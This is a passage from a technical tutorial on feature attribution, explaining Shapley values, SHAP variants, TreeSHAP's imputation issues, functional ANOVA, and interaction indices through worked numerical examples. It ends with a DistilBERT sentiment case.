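In the small model, adding x1 to the baseline raises the output by 2, but removing x1 from the full input lowers it by 6. Shapley methods average such changes. The averaging rule comes from *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), in which Lloyd Shapley studied how the members of a group should divide what they earn together.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for every group S of players, called a coalition. When a player joins a coalition, the change in v is that player's marginal contribution, which can depend on who has already joined. Under Shapley's rule, each player receives the average of their marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

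To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and use the value function F_S(x) as v(S). For F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0), there are two orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 joins first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 |
| x2 joins first | 6 − 0 = 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Average | (2 + 6)/2 = 4 | (4 + 0)/2 = 2 | 6 |

In each order, the contributions sum to 6, the difference between the prediction of 6 and the baseline output of 0, so their averages also sum to 6. The feature added second receives the whole interaction of 4, so each feature gets half of it on average.

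With d features there are d! = d·(d − 1)·...·1 orders. A feature's marginal contribution depends on which features joined before it, but not on the order in which they joined. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula:

φi = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature, and 1/3 for the set with both others.

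### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms for every game:

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The attributions sum to v for all features minus v for none | They account for the whole gap between the prediction and the reference value (completeness) |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither get the same attribution | A feature's name or column position makes no difference |
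| Dummy | A feature that never changes v gets 0 | A feature that the model ignores gets 0, provided that knowing it does not affect how the others are imputed |
| Linearity | If a game is a weighted sum of other games, its attributions are the same weighted sum | The attributions for an average of 100 trees are the averages of the attributions for each tree |

The small model shows why these axioms allow only one answer. Its game is the sum of two games. The first has a value of 2 whenever x1 is present, and the second has a value of 4 only when both features are present. In the first, x2 is a dummy, so x1 must get everything. In the second, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 2 each. Linearity requires adding these shares, so x1 gets 4 in total and x2 gets 2. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the general proof breaks every game into such pieces, each with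 a nonzero value only when every feature in a particular group is present.

The Shapley value averages over orders to satisfy symmetry. A rule that always adds x1 first would satisfy the other three axioms, and it would give x1 and x2 attributions of 2 and 4.

### From Shapley values to SHAP

Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Their contribution was to connect these values with methods such as LIME. They observed that six existing methods all describe a prediction with a linear model of the form

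g(z') = φ0 + φ1·z'1 + ... + φd·z'd,

where z'i is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing. They then asked which coefficients satisfy three properties. Local accuracy is completeness, and missingness gives an attribution of 0 to features that are absent from the explained input. Consistency applies when a model changes. If a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition stays the same or increases, its attribution must not decrease.

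*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates consistency with two decision trees. The first tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. The second tree adds 10 for anyone with a cough, which raises the average to 25 and the prediction for patients with both symptoms to 90. The older Saabas method credits features only in the order the tree checks them. The first tree checks fever first and the second checks cough first, so for a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas attribution for cough falls from 40 to 25, although cough matters more in the second tree. The Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35, while the value for fever stays at 30.

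Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy both the three properties and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee concluded that the three properties were enough because they considered symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A rule that always adds features in one fixed order also satisfies the three properties, but it usually gives different attributions from Shapley values.

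### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting the linear model g to the values of different coalitions, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit recovers the Shapley values exactly if it includes every coalition and gives a coalition of k features the weight

π = (d − 1)/[C(d, k)·k·(d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives less weight to a copy the more features it is missing. KernelSHAP's formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match these two exactly. This guarantees completeness.

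In the small model, the coalitions {x1} and {x2} each have weight 1/2. KernelSHAP therefore minimises

½·(2 − φ1)² + ½·(0 − φ2)², with φ1 + φ2 = 6.

The solution is φ1 = 4 and φ2 = 2. The simplified LIME in the previous section gave the same answer with its widest kernel, but LIME and KernelSHAP give different answers when three features interact. If an output appears only when all three are present, LIME with equal weights gives each feature a quarter of it, for a total of only three quarters, while KernelSHAP gives each feature a third.

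Twenty features form more than a million coalitions, so in practice KernelSHAP fits its linear model to a sample of them. By default, it fills in missing features by marginal imputation.

### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. To find the value of a coalition, it starts at the top of a tree and follows the branch that matches the explained input whenever the tree checks a feature in the coalition. If the feature is not in the coalition, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that took each one. TreeSHAP does this for all coalitions at once, and linearity lets it add up the results for separate trees.

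Lundberg and colleagues describe the result as a conditional expectation, but it generally isn't one. Suppose the training data contain 100 patients, of whom 40 have both fever and cough, 40 have neither, 10 have only fever and 10 have only cough. A model predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest, so the average prediction is 32. One tree can compute this model by checking fever first, and another by checking cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the results are:

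| Method | v(fever) | v(cough) | Attribution of fever | Attribution of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree checks fever first | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| TreeSHAP, tree checks cough first | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |

If the tree checks fever first and only fever is known, TreeSHAP averages over the 50 patients with fever. Forty of them have a cough, so the value is 0.8·80 = 64. If only cough is known, TreeSHAP weights the branches of the fever split by their shares of all patients, ignoring the correlation between cough and fever. Half of all patients have fever, so the value is 0.5·80 = 40. Fever and cough play identical roles in the model and the data, but their ranking depends on which one the tree checks first.

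*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with two trees that compute the same function but get different feature rankings from TreeSHAP. It also shows that TreeSHAP's game converges to neither the marginal nor the conditional game, even with very large datasets. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attributions have opposite signs in two trees with identical predictions.

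A small correction to the algorithm cannot fix this. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that computing conditional SHAP values exactly from the training data is #P-hard, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem. Exact computation for trees is feasible if the features are independent.

A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses marginal imputation with a set of background records. Its attributions depend only on those records and the function that the trees compute, so rearranging the trees without changing the function leaves the attributions the same. Both versions calculate exact Shapley values, but of different games, so someone reporting "exact" TreeSHAP values also needs to say which version they used.

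### One model, many Shapley values

The axioms determine how to divide a given game, but they don't determine which game represents the model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because researchers build the game in so many ways, citing the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any particular choice. The small model shows how much the results can vary. Suppose half the data are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 2), and we again explain the prediction of 6 at (1, 2):

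| Game | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Marginal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values. Depending on the game, x1 is more important than x2, equally important, or irrelevant.

The axioms apply to the game, which can behave differently from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that returns y² and ignores a second feature, x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, and the average is about 2.5. With conditional imputation, x and y each get 11.25, because knowing that x is 5 implies that y is 5 too. The dummy axiom still holds, since x changes the value of the game. But an auditor who expected an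 unused feature to get 0 would wrongly conclude that the model uses x.

The same thing happened with a linear model trained on real data to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. The noise made each value unique to one patient, so any single feature was enough to identify the patient and the prediction.

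One response is to extend the axioms beyond the division of a game. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values with baseline imputation are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of axioms about the model function. One of these, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its attribution. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) instead places axioms on the value function and derives a different unique method, which takes both the model and the data distribution into account. These theorems make each method's assumptions explicit, but someone still has to choose which axioms to adopt. Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms also leave the choice of baseline open, and changing only the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reversed the ranking above.

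### Is the division meaningful?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make a more basic objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They argue that Shapley values may not be a sensible way to explain the game even when everyone agrees on what the game is.

They criticize additivity, the requirement that attributions for the sum of two games equal the sum of the attributions for each. They see little meaning in adding two games and cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". They also give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the expected output is 0, so all the features get equal attributions whatever their values. For x1·x2 at (1, 100), both get 50. Raising x1 by 1 adds 100 to the output and raising x2 by 1 adds only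 1, but the equal attributions would not help someone find the change with the largest effect.

Symmetry and efficiency already force an equal split in this example, because the output needs both features, so the example does not count against additivity in particular. It does show that a Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of a small change. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, the feature's attribution is +2, but raising x would lower the output.

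Sundararajan and Najmi also give an argument for additivity. They regard attributions as a forced linear description of the model, which should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for additive models. Without it, a rule could divide the sum 10·x1 + x2 equally between the two features.

The Shapley value can also be derived without the additivity axiom, from efficiency, symmetry and a property like consistency. The economist Peyton Young proved this in 1985, and Lundberg and Lee rely on his theorem. Anyone who rejects the Shapley value because of additivity must therefore also reject efficiency, symmetry or the consistency-like property. Consistency may be easier to accept than additivity because it compares a feature's contributions in two models and doesn't require adding games together.

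Additivity can still have undesirable consequences. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives two four-player games in which adding players in order of Shapley value produces the best possible score on a standard ranking test. For the sum of the two games, the same procedure produces the worst possible score. These games came from a random search, so they show that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common in real models. Someone who needs the best ranking might still prefer a method designed for ranking.

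Efficiency also has critics. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. They also ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" They prefer to measure how much a model's prediction error increases without a feature, which they consider easier to interpret.

Kumar and colleagues have a similar concern about the average over coalitions. Each marginal contribution has a specific meaning, such as how much income adds when the postcode is already known, but the meaning of their average is less clear. When people explain an event, they usually select a few relevant comparisons instead of averaging all of them. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example of a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people would name the temperature as the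 cause, because the wings would not have grown without it. The Shapley value also ranks temperature first, with 2/3 of the credit against 1/6 for each mutation, but Kumar and colleagues object to dividing the credit at all.

Shapley attributions also depend on which features count as players. Suppose conditional imputation gives the same coalition values as the small model's original table, which are 0 with no features, 2 with x1, 0 with x2 and 6 with both. If an exact copy of x2 is added as a third player, x1's attribution rises from 4 to 4.67. x2 and its copy get 0.67 each, or 1.33 together, whereas x2 received 2 before the copy was added. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

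Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) responded in *Asymmetric Shapley values* by giving up symmetry and averaging over only certain orders, such as those in which causes join before their effects. If we know that x2 causes its copy, we average only the three orders in which x2 joins before the copy. The copy then gets 0 and x2 gets all 1.33, but x1 still gets 4.67 instead of its original 4. The method also requires causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further, arguing that Shapley explanations are fundamentally flawed, partly because they include sets of features that should not count.

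Experiments with people offer limited support for the ordinary average. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with fever and cough. They asked the participants to divide the increase of 60 over the average prediction between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. In similar tests by Lundberg and Lee, people's answers agreed better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. These experiments used very simple games and asked participants to divide a total, so they did not test whether dividing a total is a good way to explain a prediction.

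Fumagalli and colleagues use a known result from game theory, that a feature's Shapley value equals its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. In the small model, x1's attribution of 4 is its main effect of 2 plus half of the interaction of 4. Writing the average this way answers Verdinelli and Wasserman's question more directly because it gives the attribution a definite meaning, though splitting interactions equally is still a convention.

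## How does functional ANOVA connect perturbation methods with the Shapley value?

In the small model, x1's attribution is its main effect alone under ArchAttribute, the main effect plus half the interaction under the Shapley value, and the main effect plus all of the interaction under occlusion. All three attributions are sums of the same pieces with different weights. Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) is a statistical method for finding these pieces in any model.

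### Splitting a model into components

Functional ANOVA writes a model as a sum with one component for every set of features, including the empty set:

F(x) = Σ f_S(x).

With two features, the decomposition is F(x1, x2) = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2). The first term is a constant, the next two are the main effects, and the last is the interaction. Each term depends only on the features in its subscript.

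To compute the components, we start with the empty set and work up to larger ones. Each component is the value function for its set, minus the components of all the smaller sets inside it:

f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), where T runs over every subset of S except S itself.

For F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² and the baseline (0, 0), this gives:

| Set S | Value function F_S | Component f_S | Component at (1, 2) |
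|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2·x1 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 2·x1 + x1·x2² | x1·x2² | 4 |

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding, who derived it for independent features in 1948. Charles Stone extended it to dependent features in 1994. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) use a recursive definition from a 2004 paper by Giles Hooker, in which each component builds on the smaller ones.

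The components in the table match the terms of the model's formula, but they would not with another baseline. If the baseline is (0, 1), the main effect of x1 becomes 3·x1 and the interaction becomes x1·(x2² − 1). At (1, 2), each equals 3, and they still sum to 6. A model's formula therefore doesn't determine how much of its output is interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, describe this as an identification problem, because the same function has many valid decompositions. Choosing an imputation selects one.

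### What independence adds

If the features are independent, marginal and conditional imputation give the same components, and these have several useful properties. Suppose x1 is 0 or 1, x2 is 0 or 2, and all four combinations are equally common. The average output of the small model is then 2, and its components are:

| Input | F | f_∅ | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
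| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each component other than the constant averages zero over the data. The components are also orthogonal, so the product of any two of them, such as f_1·f_12, averages zero too. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of the model's output. Here f_1, f_2 and f_12 have variances of 4, 1 and 1, and the output has a variance of 6. This division of the variance gives the method its name and underlies the Sobol' indices that statisticians use to measure global importance.

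Independence also makes the interaction f_12 orthogonal to every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, so no part of it could move into a main effect. Only one decomposition has this property for a given model and data distribution.

When features are correlated, the components from the recursive definition still sum to the prediction but are generally no longer orthogonal. Researchers differ on whether to call the result functional ANOVA. Fumagalli and colleagues use the name for all three imputations, including a single baseline, which involves no variance. Herren and colleagues interpret the components as functional ANOVA effects only if the features are independent. For dependent features, Ferrere and colleagues use a different definition that keeps part of the orthogonality.

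### The same calculation in game theory

Game theorists reached the same calculation from another direction. They wanted to know how much of a coalition's value comes from the whole group, beyond what its smaller subgroups contribute. The Möbius transform gives the answer:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|)·v(T), where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself.

For two players, it is v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅). In the small model with the baseline (0, 0), this gives 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4, which is the interaction. Economists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi.

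Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree. The local explanation game gives each set of features the value v(S) = F_S(x) at a fixed input x, and the Möbius transform of this game is exactly the functional ANOVA component f_S(x). The proof takes four steps:

1. Rearranging the definition of the components shows that F_T(x) is the sum of f_L(x) over all subsets L of T.
2. We insert this sum into the Möbius transform and collect the terms for each L. The factor in front of f_L(x) is the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) over all sets T that contain L and lie within S.
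3. If L = S, the only such T is S itself, so the factor is 1.
4. If L is smaller than S, some features of S are left over, and T can include any selection of them. Half of these selections leave out an even number of features and count as +1, and the other half count as −1. The factor is therefore 0, and only f_S(x) remains.

The proof needs no assumption about the model or the data. Both calculations are special cases of a theorem that Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964, so the equality is not a deep result. It is useful because anything known about dividing a game's dividends also applies to dividing a model's components.

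Researchers had established most of this connection before 2025. For marginal imputation, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) showed in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that a feature's partial dependence plot is the constant plus the feature's main effect. They also used the decomposition to derive SHAP's equal split of each interaction among its features. Herren and colleagues related SHAP to Harsanyi dividends and functional ANOVA, also in 2022.

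Bordt and von Luxburg proved a more general version, which applies to any value function that returns F(x) when all features are known and never uses the values of unknown features. These value functions correspond one-to-one with decompositions of the model. They call the decomposition the Shapley-GAM. A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up separate functions of the features, traditionally one per feature, and the Shapley-GAM also includes interactions of every size. Fumagalli and colleagues added the Möbius view of methods other than SHAP, along with groups of features and global importance.

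The theorem covers so many value functions that even TreeSHAP's unusual game has a decomposition. In the earlier example with correlated fever and cough, the tree that checks fever first divides its prediction of 80 into a constant of 32, a fever effect of 32, a cough effect of 8 and an interaction of 8. The tree that checks cough first computes the same function, but its fever effect is 8 and its cough effect is 32. Fumagalli and colleagues classify TreeSHAP as conditional, but note that a tree can approximate the conditional averages poorly. The example suggests treating TreeSHAP as a separate imputation that depends on how the tree is built.

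### Three ways to count an interaction

The components make it possible to compare the pure, partial and full effects directly.

The pure effect of feature i is the change from adding it when no other feature is known. It equals F_i(x) − F_∅(x), which is the main effect f_i(x), so interactions have a weight of 0.

The full effect of feature i is the change in the prediction when i is removed and all other features remain known. The prediction F(x) is the sum of all the components, and the value without feature i is the sum of the components that do not include i. Their difference is the sum of the components that include i, so each interaction involving i has a weight of 1.

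The partial effect equals the Shapley value. When features are added one at a time in random order, an interaction among s features enters the total only when the last of them is added, and that feature gets all of it. Each of the s features is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/s of the interaction on average.

Fumagalli and colleagues place the main local methods in a grid with these effects on one side and the imputations on the other:

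| Effect | Weight of an interaction among s features | Baseline imputation | Marginal imputation | Conditional imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | ArchAttribute | Partial dependence plot | M plot |
| Partial | 1/s | Baseline SHAP | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
| Full | 1 | Occlusion, ICE | – | PredDiff |

Subtracting the average prediction from the two plots gives pure effects. None of the local methods in their classification combines a full effect with marginal imputation, but such a method is possible. It would average the occlusion result over many baselines.

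The simplified LIME from the section on perturbation methods falls between two rows of the grid. It moves from a partial effect towards a full effect as its kernel narrows.

A model with three features shows the different shares:

F(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

Fumagalli and colleagues use this model with independent features that average zero. Every term of the formula is then one component, whichever imputation we choose. The partial effect of x1 is x1 + (1/2)·x1·x2 + (1/3)·x1·x2·x3, and its full effect is x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3. At (2, 3, 4), the prediction is 39 and the attributions are:

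| Effect | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Partial | 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 | 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 39 |
| Full | 2 + 6 + 24 = 32 | 3 + 6 + 24 = 33 | 4 + 24 = 28 | 93 |

Feature x3 has the largest pure effect but the smallest partial and full effects, because it is not part of the interaction between x1 and x2. ArchAttribute would therefore rank x3 first and SHAP would rank it last, even with the same model and baseline.

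Comparing the three effects can reveal interactions, because a feature's pure and full effects differ only if it takes part in at least one. But the effects can be equal even when the feature has interactions, because interactions can cancel. For example, if x1 had an interaction of +3 with x2 and −3 with x3, its pure, partial and full effects would all be equal.

### Telling the two causes of disagreement apart

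Two methods in the grid can disagree because they impute missing features differently, weight interactions differently, or both. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted models to simulated data with known formulas, which lets us examine each cause separately. The features came from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and they explained the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1).

One formula was 2·x1 + x2² + x3³. It has no interactions, so a feature's pure, partial and full effects are the same under baseline imputation, and also under marginal imputation. But the choice of imputation alone can change the attribution. When x2 = 1, using the average feature values as the baseline gives x2 an attribution of 1² − 0² = 1, because x2 averages 0. Marginal imputation gives it 1² − 1 = 0, because x2² averages 1 over the data.

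Another formula was 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3. When the features were uncorrelated, all three imputations gave the same results, but the attribution of x1 still depended on how the interactions were counted. Its pure effect was 2, its partial effect was about 2.83 and its full effect was 4.

More generally, baseline imputation with the average input as the baseline matches marginal imputation if the model is linear. If the features are independent, the two also match for models like the second one, where each feature appears at most once in any term and without powers. The small model fails this condition because it contains x2². With the four equally common inputs from before, the model returns 1.5 at the average input, (0.5, 1), but its average output is 2, so the two imputations would have different reference values.

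### What a single number per feature leaves out

Once a method has combined the components into one number per feature, nobody can recover them from the result. At (1, 2), the small model has Shapley values of 4 and 2, and so does the model 4·x1 + x2, which has no interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model uses main effects or complex interactions.

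This also explains why the points in a SHAP plot usually scatter vertically for people with the same value of a feature. With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value of x1 in the small model is 2·x1 + x1·x2²/2. For x1 = 1, it is 2 if x2 is 0, 4 if x2 is 2, and 10 if x2 is 4. The main effect is 2 in all three cases, so the scatter comes from the interaction. When Bordt and von Luxburg reported more of the interactions separately for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from similar past cases, the points for age moved closer to a single curve.

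Hiabu and colleagues give an example in which a feature's main effect and its share of an interaction cancel. The model is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, and the features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.3. With marginal imputation, when x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0. A reader who sees only the SHAP value might think that x1 played no part in this prediction.

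Hiabu and colleagues conclude from this that when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it lists every interaction. That seems too strong. The SHAP value of zero is correct as a total, because the main effect and x1's share of the interaction cancel out, and for some purposes the total is what someone needs. But anyone who took the zero to mean that the model ignored x1 would be wrong, and they couldn't tell from the SHAP value alone.

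### Effects for groups of features

The same three effects exist for groups. The pure joint effect of a group S is F_S(x) − F_∅(x), which contains every non-constant component that uses only members of S. The full joint effect is the drop in output when all of S is removed, and it contains every component that uses at least one member of S.

In the three-feature model at (2, 3, 4), the group of x1 and x2 has a pure joint effect of 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. Its full joint effect also includes the interaction among all three features, which brings it to 11 + 24 = 35. One partial effect treats the group as a single player and splits the three-way interaction equally between the group and x3, so the group gets 11 + 12 = 23. *Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) extends Shapley's axioms to groups in another way. It also measures a group's average contribution, but with different weights.

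In this scheme, occluding an image patch measures a full joint effect. It gives the whole patch one number, which counts each interaction between pixels in the patch once. Summing the occlusion results for the separate pixels would count an interaction between two of them twice. The choice of patches or superpixels therefore affects how much of a model's behaviour appears as interaction between features and how much is hidden within individual features.

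### Effects for interactions

A joint effect measures what a group contributes in total, whereas an interaction effect excludes what its members contribute separately. For two features i and j, it starts from the difference

v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T),

where T is the set of other features already known. If T is empty, this is the pure interaction f_ij(x). If T contains all the other features, it is the full interaction, which adds every larger interaction that involves both i and j. A partial interaction averages over different sets T.

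*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains why someone might want to measure interactions. A sentiment model has to combine the word "not" with the word it negates, and this should appear as an interaction. If it does not, the model probably needs fixing.

Listing every interaction is rarely practical because d features give 2^d components, one for each coalition. Researchers therefore set an order limit k and report only the effects of sets with at most k features. For these effects to sum to the prediction minus the reference value, they must include the larger interactions, which the best-known methods distribute differently.

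The older Shapley interaction index averages the difference above over random orders in which the pair joins as a unit. It does not satisfy completeness. Three newer methods do:

- Shapley-Taylor values report the pure effect for every set smaller than k. Each larger interaction goes in equal parts to its subsets of exactly k features.
- n-Shapley values, from Bordt and von Luxburg, take the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets and then adjust the effects of smaller sets so that the total is right. For k = 2, the adjustment subtracts half of each pair's effect from both of its members.
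- Faith-SHAP, from *Faith-Shap* (2022), extends the regression behind KernelSHAP. It looks for the single-feature and group effects that best reproduce the value of every coalition, using the same Shapley weights.

Suppose an output of 60 appears only when four features are all present, and the order limit is 2. The definitions give these results:

| Method | Each of the 4 features | Each of the 6 pairs | Sum |
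|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 15 | 20 | 180 |
| n-Shapley values | −15 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-SHAP | −12 | 18 | 60 |
| Shapley-Taylor values | 0 | 10 | 60 |

No feature or pair does anything by itself in this model, so every nonzero number in the table results from the order limit. The negative values are easy to misread. Someone who looked only at the n-Shapley values for single features would think that each feature lowered the output. Shapley-Taylor values avoid this because Dhamdhere and colleagues require, as an axiom, that the effects of sets smaller than k contain no larger interactions. However, Shapley-Taylor values describe incomplete inputs less accurately. With three of the four features present, the true output is 0, but the Shapley-Taylor effects add up to 30 and the Faith-SHAP effects to 18.

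*Faith-Shap* argues that this kind of accuracy is a more natural requirement than the axiom behind Shapley-Taylor values. Extending Shapley's four axioms to interactions does not determine a unique method, so each proposal adds another requirement. A user who wants to read single effects in isolation has reason to prefer Shapley-Taylor values, while one who wants a simple approximation of the model on partial inputs has reason to prefer Faith-SHAP.

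The choice of imputation matters here, as it does for single features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley-Taylor values with marginal imputation always assign zero to a feature the model ignores, but may not with conditional imputation.

### From the Shapley value to the full decomposition

All three complete methods give the ordinary Shapley value at k = 1 and the full decomposition at k = d, because every interaction then has its own entry. Raising the limit k from 1 to d makes the explanation longer and leaves fewer interactions to redistribute.

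The methods can agree even when k is much smaller than d. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model has no interactions among more than k features, all three methods with limit k return its components exactly. This holds for marginal imputation, and for conditional imputation if the features are independent. In particular, SHAP values with marginal imputation reproduce the curves of an additive model without interactions, even strongly nonlinear ones, up to a constant shift of each curve. They checked this with a GAM trained on US census data about travel, and the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

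The k needed for a realistic model is less clear. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features in a model's components, weighting each component by its absolute size. This average varied widely between models. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions among many features. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees of interaction, although they tended to be less accurate than a GAM. Ferrere and colleagues, by contrast, found that main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output.

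These findings are compatible because variance squares each component, so many tiny interactions may add little to it even though their absolute sizes still add up. The two papers also used different decompositions for correlated features. A limit of 2 may often be enough to summarize what mostly drives a model. It is less reliable for a single unusual prediction, where a large interaction could matter a great deal while adding little to the overall variance.

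The components are also hard to estimate. Under marginal or conditional imputation, each component combines several averages, all of which contain sampling noise. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with artificial models in which the only interaction was among a known number of features. With up to a million samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but could not measure it with a reasonable number of samples. With few samples, the estimates also showed effects for smaller sets of features that had none in the model.

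The amount of computation also depends on the effect. A pure or full effect of one feature needs only two values of the game, and a pure or full interaction among s features needs 2^s. Exact partial effects generally need all 2^d values. Hiabu and colleagues reduce the computation for tree ensembles by decomposing each tree separately. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, decomposing them separately requires 10 averages instead of 31.

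### "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable"

The earlier example of the word "but" comes from an experiment in which Fumagalli and colleagues applied all three effects to DistilBERT, a small language model trained on general text and then on film reviews from IMDB. The model scores sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers removed the punctuation and replaced missing words with the model's placeholder for a hidden word, which is a form of baseline imputation.

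The full sentence scored about 0.81, and the sentence with every word hidden scored about 0.54. The model's output is therefore tilted towards positive even with no words visible, and complete attributions must sum to the difference between the two scores, which is only about 0.28.

| Effect | "enjoyable" | "bad" | "acting" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | positive | negative | negative | negative |
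| Partial | more strongly positive | less strongly negative | less strongly negative | positive |

The partial effect of "but" is positive, so its shares of the interactions must outweigh its negative main effect. The full effects are mostly positive across the sentence, which also suggests many positive interactions.

The researchers then computed n-Shapley values with a limit of 2 to locate these interactions. Two pairs stood out with strong positive effects: "bad" with "but", and "but" with "enjoyable". This fits the grammar of the sentence, where "but" introduces a contrast. The grammar doesn't justify the negative effect of "acting", which Fumagalli and colleagues suspect comes from a bias in the model.

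This reading of the grammar is tentative because the researchers wrote the sentence themselves, and a plausible pattern in one sentence is weak evidence about how the model treats "but" elsewhere. The effects of the two pairs also include shares of interactions among three or more words. The pure interactions, which the researchers also computed, exclude those shares and isolate what each pair does alone.

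### Interactions depend on the scale of the output

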